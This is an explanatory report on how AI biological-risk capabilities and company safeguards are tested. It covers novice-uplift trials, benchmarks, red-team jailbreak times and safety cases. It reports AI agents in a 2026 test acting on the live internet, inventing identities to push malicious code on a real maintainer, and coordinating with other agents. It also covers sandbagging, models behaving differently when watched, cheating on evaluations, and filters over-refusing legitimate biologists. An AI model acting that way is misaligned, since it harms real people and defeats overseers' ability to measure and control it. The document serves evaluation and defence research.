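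OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

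Embedded evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account.

So far the pledges have done little for biology. Anthropic divides its outside evaluators into three tiers and places SecureBio in the lowest, where it conducts narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results. The policy gave SecureBio more freedom when it reviewed the February risk report. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on whether models follow their developers' intentions and on safeguards during training and internal use. Neither company has named a government institute among these evaluators,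 so ministers will learn from this work mostly what the evaluators publish.

### What a tester has to protect

Testers with deeper access have more to protect. A dishonest evaluator, or anyone who stole an evaluator's login to a helpful-only model, could get the answers that the company's safeguards are supposed to block. Transcripts in which a model correctly explains dangerous work are also hazardous, so an institute has to control who can read and copy them, though some experts must read them to check the answers. Details of how testers got past a company's filters need similar protection.

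The institute's questions can be as sensitive as the answers, because a question based on intelligence may reveal which attack the government fears or what it knows about a group. If the model runs on the company's computers, the institute has to send its questions there. It can avoid this by running a copy of the model on government machines, which may be what "testing in classified environments" refers to in the American agreements. But the government then has to guard the model's weights, which are among the company's most valuable property and would be dangerous if stolen.

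A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that processes data without showing it to the testers or the company, might one day protect both the testers' questions and the company's model. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient and easier to use before testers can rely on them at scale. Until then, they recommend ordinary precautions from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and rooms at the company where evaluators can read documents but not take them away.

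Companies and governments have not agreed how to apply such precautions. A report by RUSI, a British defence and security research organisation, found that access arrangements vary enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements. Testers and companies have no shared vocabulary for these arrangements, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. An institute that tests models from several companies may therefore have to follow a different set of rules for each.

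### When AISI's agents reached the internet

A tester also has to contain the model. AISI failed to do so in July 2026, during a routine test of cyber abilities. Its researchers tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

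In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a real maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts and material. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice it until 28 July, when it detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

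AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do in the hands of a capable attacker, so none of the agents had to break out of its test environment. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, mistakes in AISI's instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents misbehaved in other runs where the instructions were correct. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

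Private testers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three in which its models had reached real systems from test environments run by outside firms, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. In an OpenAI test run by the security firm Irregular, a supposedly isolated model could reach the internet. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, which the model attacked as if it were part of the exercise. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario, which shows that a single error by a shared tester can affect several companies.

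AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and changed its test designs. It could then resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A security failure therefore also delays testing, while companies may continue to release models. In a follow-up on 23 October, AISI (2026) said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Australian government guidance published in November, *Securing AI testing environments*, similarly warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards.

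The incident did not involve biology, and a question-and-answer biological test needs no internet connection. Agents that use biological software are harder to test securely. With open internet access, they might contact real laboratories or suppliers, but cutting off that access would make the test less realistic. AISI says it already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations, which presumably include the biological ones.

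## How biological capability is measured

Question-and-answer tests are the easiest biological tests to run securely, but they least resemble a real attack. Testers get more realistic results by asking a model to write out a whole laboratory procedure, giving it software tools and a design task, or watching novices use it in a laboratory. Question sets are routine, but laboratory trials take so much time and effort that very few models go through one. The more realistic tests also produce less alarming results. Models outscore specialists on most question sets, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI did no better on the main measure than novices without it.

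### Question sets

The best-known question set is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. It covers laboratory methods and how to work out why an experiment failed and fix it, which people usually learn through practice. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts who took portions of the test averaged 22%, while the latest models, answering alone, scored 55% to 61%. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score shows that a model has knowledge an attacker could use, but not that it could guide someone through an attack.

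Scores from different reports may not be comparable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a new AI model called Beam, puts the full test at 279 questions, while Hindustan Times gives 322. The technical report also leaves out the 172 questions that need images, so Beam's score is based on only the other 107.

AISI uses its own questions and keeps them private. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. The best models scored up to 60% higher than the biologists in relative terms, or about 61%. On biology troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms, or a little over 80%. Other language models mark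 the answers, and AISI is still working on how to check their marking.

The closest published American example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISSI. Experts selected its 600 questions, which cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Scale told FedScoop that about 30 frontier models were generally 50% accurate and that the best reached roughly 67%. DualChem also compares the models' assessments of how dangerous each question is with the experts' assessments, and the two often differed. Even when a model identified a question as potentially harmful, it usually answered. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

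Scale presents DualChem as a way to study how much help a novice can get. But its published scores are for models answering alone, so they show what help a novice could draw on without measuring how much better the novice would do with it.

METR (2026), a post by a co-author of the laboratory trial, estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to build. LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, cost $2.9 million. Testers can then run either test on a new model fairly cheaply. When models did worse than experts, their low scores helped companies rule out serious danger. Models now usually do better than experts, so companies can no longer use a question set to rule out such danger, and a high score is much harder to interpret than a low one was.

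### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Testers need a comparison group to measure how much a model helps. Suppose a share *p₁* of people succeed at a task with the model and a share *p₀* succeed with only the resources they would otherwise have. Testers can express the model's uplift as the difference, *p₁ − p₀*, or as the ratio, *p₁ / p₀*.

Uplift can be reported as a difference or a ratio, and the choice can change which model looks worse. If one model raises success from 2% to 6%, the uplift is 4 percentage points, or threefold. If another raises success on a different task from 40% to 60%, the uplift is 20 points but only 1.5-fold. The difference is usually more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. In 1,000 attempts, the first model would add 40 successes and the second 200.

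*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on biology tasks that people can do entirely on a computer. Some novices could use several AI models over long sessions, while others had only the internet. The researchers recorded each participant's best answer and confidence at regular intervals, which showed when the models helped and when they stopped helping. According to the comparison of uplift studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the study involved 57 novices, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. They also did better than experts on some tasks.

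That is a large effect, but the ratio doesn't measure how good the novices became. A rise from 5% to 21% and a rise from 20% to 83% are both about fourfold.

The novices also seem to have got less from the models than they could have. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, about half of what the latest models score alone. The gap may be partly because the study used older models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But novices also have to ask the right questions and notice wrong answers, and neither difficulty arises when a model takes the test alone.

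### Written protocols

A laboratory protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions, and one missing step can make it useless. AISI tests this kind of planning by asking models for detailed protocols for biological procedures that have both legitimate and harmful uses. It scores each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. Specialists can score the protocols, but it takes them a long time. For its published results, AISI used language models to do the scoring, then had selected protocols carried out in a laboratory to check the scores.

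Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. They do in seconds work that takes a human expert several hours, so most of the cost of such a test comes from marking and laboratory checks.

AISI has also tested whether AI helps people without expertise write virology protocols. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, and even the low end is a substantial effect. But odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% had succeeded without AI, about 54% would have succeeded with it, or 2.7 times as many. If 50% had succeeded without AI, the figure with it would be about 82%, or 1.6 times as many. AISI's report gives the odds ratio but not the two success rates, so readers can't tell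 how much AI raised the success rate.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists two planning studies from 2024, one in which 15 small teams played attackers and another with 30 experts. Neither found significant uplift. A later trial found 2.53-fold uplift with Anthropic's Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with Sonnet 4. Better models probably explain some of the change, although the studies also differed in their tasks and participants.

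A feasible protocol can still fail, depending on who follows it. An expert knows what "handle the cells gently" involves, but a novice may not. Tests of written protocols can't measure that difference.

### Agents with software tools

In an agent test, the model has to do the work on a computer instead of describing it. AISI gives an agent web search and biology software and asks it to produce a design file for a piece of DNA. In the easier version, the agent is told which database entries to fetch, and in the harder one it has to work out what it needs. By December 2025, models could retrieve the right sequences even with general instructions, but they struggled to complete the whole design. AISI thought such help might still cut this kind of work from weeks to days.

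In SecureBio's ABC-Bench, which includes design work and instructions for laboratory robots, every AI agent tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks. The agents did worst where they could not rely on published knowledge. In ABLE, another SecureBio test, agents used protein-design software effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a long series of steps.

The testers have to build a realistic software environment for these tasks and pay for the computing. The amount of computing they allow can also affect the result. In a 2026 study of agent evaluations, AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed how capable the agents appeared. Even when an agent produces a correct file, all the physical work remains to be done.

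Coding agents have created a different problem for testers. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that specialists used to separate the risk of chatbots helping novices gain existing knowledge from the risk of biological AI tools helping experts do new things. A coding agent could combine these risks by modifying or building a biological tool for someone who lacks the programming skill. That person might then avoid the safeguards on the original tool.

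A study AISI published on 26 October 2026 tested whether coding agents can rebuild such tools. AISI wanted to know what the agents' performance meant for managed access, the practice of giving a sensitive tool only to approved users. If an agent can build a good copy from the scientific paper, developers would have to think about what they put in the paper as well as who gets the tool. A failure would be weaker evidence, since it might mean only that the agent had too little time, data or computing power.

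On the same day, AISI published a study of a different safeguard for biological tools, the removal of dangerous data before training. The filtering worked well on open-weight protein models and left their other abilities largely intact, but AISI warned that further training might undo it. Restricting access and filtering data both work best against people who cannot build or retrain a model, and coding agents could make that group smaller. Neither study measures whether a person could make anything physical from the output of a rebuilt or retrained tool.

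### Novices in a real laboratory

The first laboratory studies were very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was a pilot in which volunteers with no laboratory experience attempted one common but complex task, some using ChatGPT and the internet and others using only the internet. Anthropic ran a trial with eight people in 2025 and found no evidence of uplift. With so few participants, only a very large effect would have been clear.

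Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then ran a much larger trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could choose among the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters off.

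The participants worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless virus to represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to work out which equipment and materials they needed. Assessors checked each sample against fixed criteria without knowing which group it came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

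Four people with AI completed all three, and five without it. The table gives the success rates for each task, as reported in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
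| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and the AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in cell culture was significant (80% against 62.5%). That result calls for caution because the researchers compared several tasks in two sets of participants, so one difference could reach significance by chance. The AI group's lead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked is a better sign that AI helped somewhat.

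The trial cost $1.9 million, less than LAB-Bench did, and took four people more than a year. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, provided part of the funding and was consulted on aspects of the design, but had no authority over it.

### How little the trial could detect

On the main measure, 5.2% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. That is an uplift of −1.4 percentage points, or a ratio of 0.79, but the difference in successes was only one person. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it.

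If AI doubled a novice's chance of success from the internet group's 6.6%, about 13.2% of the AI group should succeed, or 10 of 77 people. The researchers compared the groups with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in AI's favour. For 10 successes against five, that probability is about 14%, well above the usual 5% limit for a significant result. So even a result that exactly matched a doubling would have been reported as no significant difference. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to reach significance, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate.

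Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if the true odds ratio was 2. That corresponds to an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, slightly less than a doubling. For an odds ratio of 3, which corresponds to about 17% succeeding with AI, the chance rises to 73%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling.

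The test was weaker than the researchers had planned because the work turned out to be much harder for novices than almost anyone had expected. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had expected 12% and 27%.

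The trial is more informative about very large effects. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models therefore looks unlikely for novices working under these conditions, while a modest one looks more likely than none. The trial does not prove that AI gives novices no help.

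### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows people what to do with their hands. If this explanation is right, better chatbots might not change the result much.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans argue that the models themselves were often at fault. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they examined the cloning task, which begins with choosing materials, a step participants can do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials but only 12 had finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on stage. But participants' notebooks showed that many had asked for a mixture of right and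 wrong materials and then used the wrong ones, often on a model's advice. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

If a better model had led all 60 people who requested any materials to choose the right ones, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 participants (32%) would have finished, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, since people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed anyway. But they also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

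Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Drawing on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, but only 12% managed virus production. If novices can learn much of this from videos, AI can add less uplift, but the danger without AI is greater than many people assumed, which an uplift figure alone does not show.

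### How AISI's findings fit with the trial

AISI reports that novices in its own laboratory studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI, and that those who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. This seems to contradict the Active Site trial, where heavier use did not predict success at cell culture.

The two sets of findings are compatible, though. Some novices with AI also succeeded in the Active Site trial, but so did some without it. AISI states that success is possible but gives no figure for a comparison group. People who converse more with a model may also be more persistent, which would help them with or without AI. AISI's strongest number, the 4.7-fold increase in the odds, is for writing a protocol, and the Active Site trial shows how much can go wrong between a protocol and a finished product. A large effect on protocol writing could shrink to a modest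 effect in the lab, which a trial of 153 people could easily miss.

AISI has said it hopes to publish more of its laboratory results. Outsiders could judge those results from the number of participants and the success rates of both groups, and publishing these figures would not reveal any dangerous method.

The more serious limitation is that the models tested are now old. The Active Site participants used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the later weeks. No one appears to have published a finished laboratory trial with 2026 models. In its post, METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between, and suggests that AI safety institutes could run them. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly easy. Waiting months for a result makes sense only if a company can still strengthen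 a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do for an open-weight model.

Novices are also the easiest people to study. Helping a trained team design something new could matter more, but skilled teams are hard to recruit, and success is hard to define in advance for research nobody has done. Trials with these teams would also need much tighter supervision, because the participants might learn something dangerous.

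Even a clear result would have to be converted into an estimate of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They expected risk to rise less than skill, which is reasonable given the other obstacles an attacker faces.

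### What can distort a result

A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has confirmed that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging and found no model reasoning about underperforming. In a few cases, however, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The search could detect sandbagging only if the model had written down its intention. AISI's detection methods also became less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task, partly because deliberate failures look much like genuine mistakes.

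Weak prompting is probably a more common reason for a low score. A model may do much better with clearer instructions, better tools or more time to reason. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot retrain them and does not give them as much computing power as they could use. An attacker with months might get more out of a model than a tester with a week. Some participants in the laboratory trial also failed to make full use of the models. Participants received four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have commented on it.

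Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A biology agent with web access could similarly find a published answer instead of working it out. Companies may also train a model on a widely circulated test, deliberately or not, and the model then reproduces answers it could not have worked out.

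Keeping the questions secret is the main defence against that. Scale holds back DualChem's data for this reason, and SecureBio has several unpublished sets, including one on human pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. But outsiders cannot check whether secret questions are fair, whether the marking is right or whether the experts who set the human baseline were well chosen. AISI's trends report also omits the names of models and companies, so readers can see that the best models have overtaken biologists on its questions but not which company's model did so first. An institute could let a few cleared outside scientists inspect its questions and re-mark a sample of answers, which would expose many of these errors without publishing the test.

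## How company safeguards are tested

A model that outscores virologists is of little use to an attacker who cannot get it to answer. Companies therefore place several safeguards between the user and the model, and red teams measure how long it takes to get past them. The company then has to judge whether that much work would deter an attacker.

### The layers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards that a leading company might use if its model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper was a joint project of AISI, Redwood Research, MATS and MIT.

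The innermost safeguard is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which stops people who simply ask. A jailbreak can get past this training, so the company also runs separate programs, called filters, that check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. The output filter checks the question and answer together, so it can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking request. An attacker has to get past the model's training and both filters at once.

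Filters that judge one message at a time can miss a person who spreads a plan over fifty harmless-looking questions. Account monitoring is meant to catch them. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. Staff review the worst cases and report them to the authorities. The company also checks customers' identities, because a ban achieves little if the user can quickly open another account.

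OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run programmes that vet users before giving them advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). If approved scientists can get fuller answers, the company can be stricter with everyone else.

All these layers become less effective as people discover new jailbreaks. The imagined company pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on the ones it learns about. It also has to make sure the safeguards stay on. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off during 133 million chats with contractors. Red-teaming the normal product would not have revealed this.

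### Five steps

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out how a developer should test such a system.

The developer starts by stating what the safeguards must achieve. Testers need a claim they can try to disprove, not just a usage policy that forbids customers from seeking help with biological weapons. The claim might be that people with no relevant training and less than $30,000 cannot get answers that bring them substantially closer to a known biological weapon. It needs to describe the attacker because safeguards that stop these novices might not slow down a trained team.

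Next, the developer lists its safeguards, which AISI sorts into three kinds. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful output from the model, access safeguards keep dangerous people from using it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working. AISI leaves protection against model theft to other guidance.

The third step is to gather evidence. A developer can run a fixed set of harmful requests and count the refusals, attack the system with automated tools, or hire a red team. A fixed set is cheap and easy to repeat, but it can make a model look safer than it is. If the model refuses 99 of 100 requests, an attacker will look for the method that got past it and reuse it. A red team also looks for methods that work and reuses them, so its results are closer to what a determined attacker would achieve. AISI also wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's.

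The developer then plans how it will retest the safeguards after release, and judges whether they are good enough only once it has that plan. AISI chose this order because the judgement has to cover the period after release as well as the day itself. Safeguards with good test results should not pass if the developer has no plan for new jailbreaks. AISI also suggests that developers show their reasoning to outside reviewers and publish a version with sensitive details removed.

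The five steps do not specify how effective a developer's safeguards must be. If safeguards must "prevent" misuse, every model AISI has tested would fail.

### What red teams have found

AISI reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It also compared two leading models released six months apart and found that an expert needed about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the later one.

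In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, said that his team took about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Part of that gap reflects a basic failure by the first model's developer, since the ten-minute attack was already public and the testers only had to try it. Even so, safeguards that take some of the best attackers in the world seven hours to break are a real obstacle to an amateur.

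A model's safeguards are also stronger on some subjects than on others. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A screenshot of a chatbot saying something vile is therefore very weak evidence about its protection against biological misuse.

Companies differ by a similar amount. Among the latest models from different developers, which Davies did not name, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

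More capable models are only slightly better at recognising a trick. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security firm Gray Swan, differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance to attack. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's explanation that the variation is "usually driven by how much company effort and resource" has gone into defences. A company with a weak result could therefore usually have fixed it by putting more effort and resources into its defences.

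AISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its filters, which Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. Davies said that in both cases his team found several attacks, reported them and helped fix the weaknesses they exposed. He did not say how long the repaired systems then resisted attack, so the benefit of the joint work is hard to measure.

It is unclear whether the time needed to get past safeguards will keep rising. In 2026 the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. That is no longer than the seven hours needed the year before, but hacking is a different subject, so the figure doesn't extend the biological trend. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended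 systems. When software searches for jailbreaks, hours of expert labour become a poor measure of difficulty. Davies had already called the measure "pretty rough", and he expects attackers to improve along with the defences.

### From hours to an estimate of risk

If a red team needs seven hours to get past a model's safeguards, the company still has to decide whether that is enough to release the model. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example safety case as one way to decide. Safety cases predate modern AI, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of the term from a British defence ministry standard.

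The developer in the example has to show that its model, with safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a chosen threshold. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps a novice would have to take. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as useful as the answer the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red-teamer that relates hours of work to requests fulfilled.

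The developer measures the effect of bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. During the main test, instead of banning testers, it tells them when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their hours. A different team estimates the size of the penalty by finding out how long a banned user needs to regain access.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these quantities interact. An attacker has 100 hours to spend in a month. He needs 10 hours to find a universal jailbreak, which then gets him four harmful answers an hour. The company bans his account after 20 such answers, and he needs five hours to get another. Each round of 20 answers therefore takes him 10 hours, half of them to replace the account. He has 90 hours left after his search, enough for nine rounds, or 180 answers.

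The table shows how the total changes if the jailbreak takes 40 hours to find, if the company bans accounts after four answers, or both. In the last column, the company also patches the jailbreak each time it bans an account, so the user has to find a new jailbreak.

| Invented case | Answers in a month if the jailbreak keeps working | Answers if the company repairs it at each ban |
|---|---|---|
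| 10-hour search, ban after 20 answers | 180 | 100 |
| 40-hour search, ban after 20 | 120 | 40 |
| 10-hour search, ban after 4 | 60 | 24 |
| 40-hour search, ban after 4 | 40 | 8 |

Making the jailbreak four times as hard to find cuts the total by only a third if the attacker has to find it once, but by 60% if he has to find a new one after every ban. A red team that reports only the time to the first jailbreak therefore leaves out much of what determines the risk. The risk also depends on whether somebody posts the jailbreak online, because the next attacker then skips the search and gets 200 answers, however long the jailbreak took to find.

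A count of answers is still not an estimate of harm. Clymer and colleagues bridge the gap with what they call an uplift model, which treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose that an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and needs *r* of them answered. With no safeguards this takes *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards he also spends *E* days on evading them. If *p₁* is his chance of success with the unprotected model and *p₂* his chance with the protected one, then

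*p₂*(*r*/*Q* + *E*) = *p₁*(*r*/*Q*).

If safeguards make ten days of questions take 30 days, an attacker has the same chance of success on day 30 that he would have had on day 10 without them. Many attackers would give up in between. The developer averages the chance of success over the lengths of time that attackers are likely to persist, then multiplies by the number of attempts a year and the harm from each success. It repeats the calculation for a world without the model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

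To continue with invented numbers, suppose that 20 novices a year make a serious attempt and that each success would kill 1,000 people. An attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time with no AI, 1% of the time with the unprotected model and 0.2% of the time with the protected one. The expected deaths are 20, 200 and 40 a year, so the unprotected model adds 180 and the protected one adds 20. A company with a threshold of 50 added deaths a year could release the protected model. But if the true number of attempts is 60 a year, the same safeguards would leave 60 added deaths, which exceeds the threshold.

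That sensitivity is the main weakness of the method. A red team can measure hours quite well, but nobody has a good count of the people who would attempt a biological attack if it were easier. The paper calls the work a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and acknowledges that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose each one so that errors overstate the risk. Too much caution is also a problem, because a company that keeps raising false alarms will find it easy to ignore its own estimates.

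The risk model is probably most useful after the AI is released. The developer keeps its red team working and, if the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a novice's project takes a long time even with the AI's full help. A one-month response was therefore fast enough in that simulation, but the one-month figure is arbitrary, according to the paper.

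The argument depends on the attacker being slow, like a novice who needs many answers over weeks or months. The authors say it is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, which may be all that a trained team lacking one piece of expertise needs. A safeguard that holds for seven hours might not stop such a team, and a repair made within a month could come too late.

### The cost to honest biologists

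Stricter filters and faster bans also affect people with good reasons to ask. A vaccine researcher may ask the same question about a virus as an attacker. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine.

Attackers are also rare, so even an accurate filter will mostly block legitimate questions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users send a million biology questions a month and 100 come from attackers. A filter that blocks 95% of the attackers' questions and only 1% of everyone else's would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so about 99% of the blocked questions would be legitimate.

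Bans make false alarms more harmful. A virologist who asked 500 questions a month would set off this filter about five times by mistake. She would keep her account if the company banned users after 20 alerts, but would probably lose it if the limit were four. Faster bans, which helped so much in the earlier calculation, would therefore lock out some of the people with the most to gain from the model. Some of them would presumably move to a less careful company or to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

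Vetted access is the usual answer. Guerra, of RAND, wants "managed access and not blanket prohibitions", and cites the controls on human genome data as a precedent. She thinks safeguards will work only if they "preserve meaningful utility for beneficial research". Deciding who counts as a legitimate user is difficult. A professor at a well-known university is easy to check, but a student, a start-up or a laboratory in a country with no register of researchers is harder. A criminal could also steal an approved scientist's account.

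False refusals get much less attention in testing than jailbreaks. AISI's summary of its five steps doesn't include measuring how many legitimate questions the safeguards block. The example safety case covers only harm, so a developer could satisfy it with a model that refused to discuss biology at all. Davies gave no false-refusal rates alongside his jailbreak times, so his figures don't show whether the model that took seven hours to jailbreak had become better at telling attackers from scientists or just refused more biology questions overall. An institute could find out by running working biologists' questions through the same safeguards and publishing the false-refusal rates with the jailbreak times.

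### Why open-weight models are different

All these methods depend on the company running the model. Once the company publishes the weights, it can no longer filter use, ban accounts or fix flaws in the copies people download. Only the refusals remain, because they are part of the model.

Those refusals offer little protection, since RAND found them cheap and easy to remove in the 2026 tests described earlier. Guerra said that many capable actors could obtain a highly capable model and strip its safeguards. She also noted that companies' hosted models are not tamper-proof. However, a company can respond when someone breaks the safeguards on a hosted model.

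The earlier example shows how much that response matters. If the attacker spends one hour removing the refusals and then gets four answers an hour for the remaining 99 hours, he ends the month with 396 answers, more than twice the worst total in the table for a hosted model. He doesn't have to remove the refusals again the next month, and he can give the altered copy to anyone.

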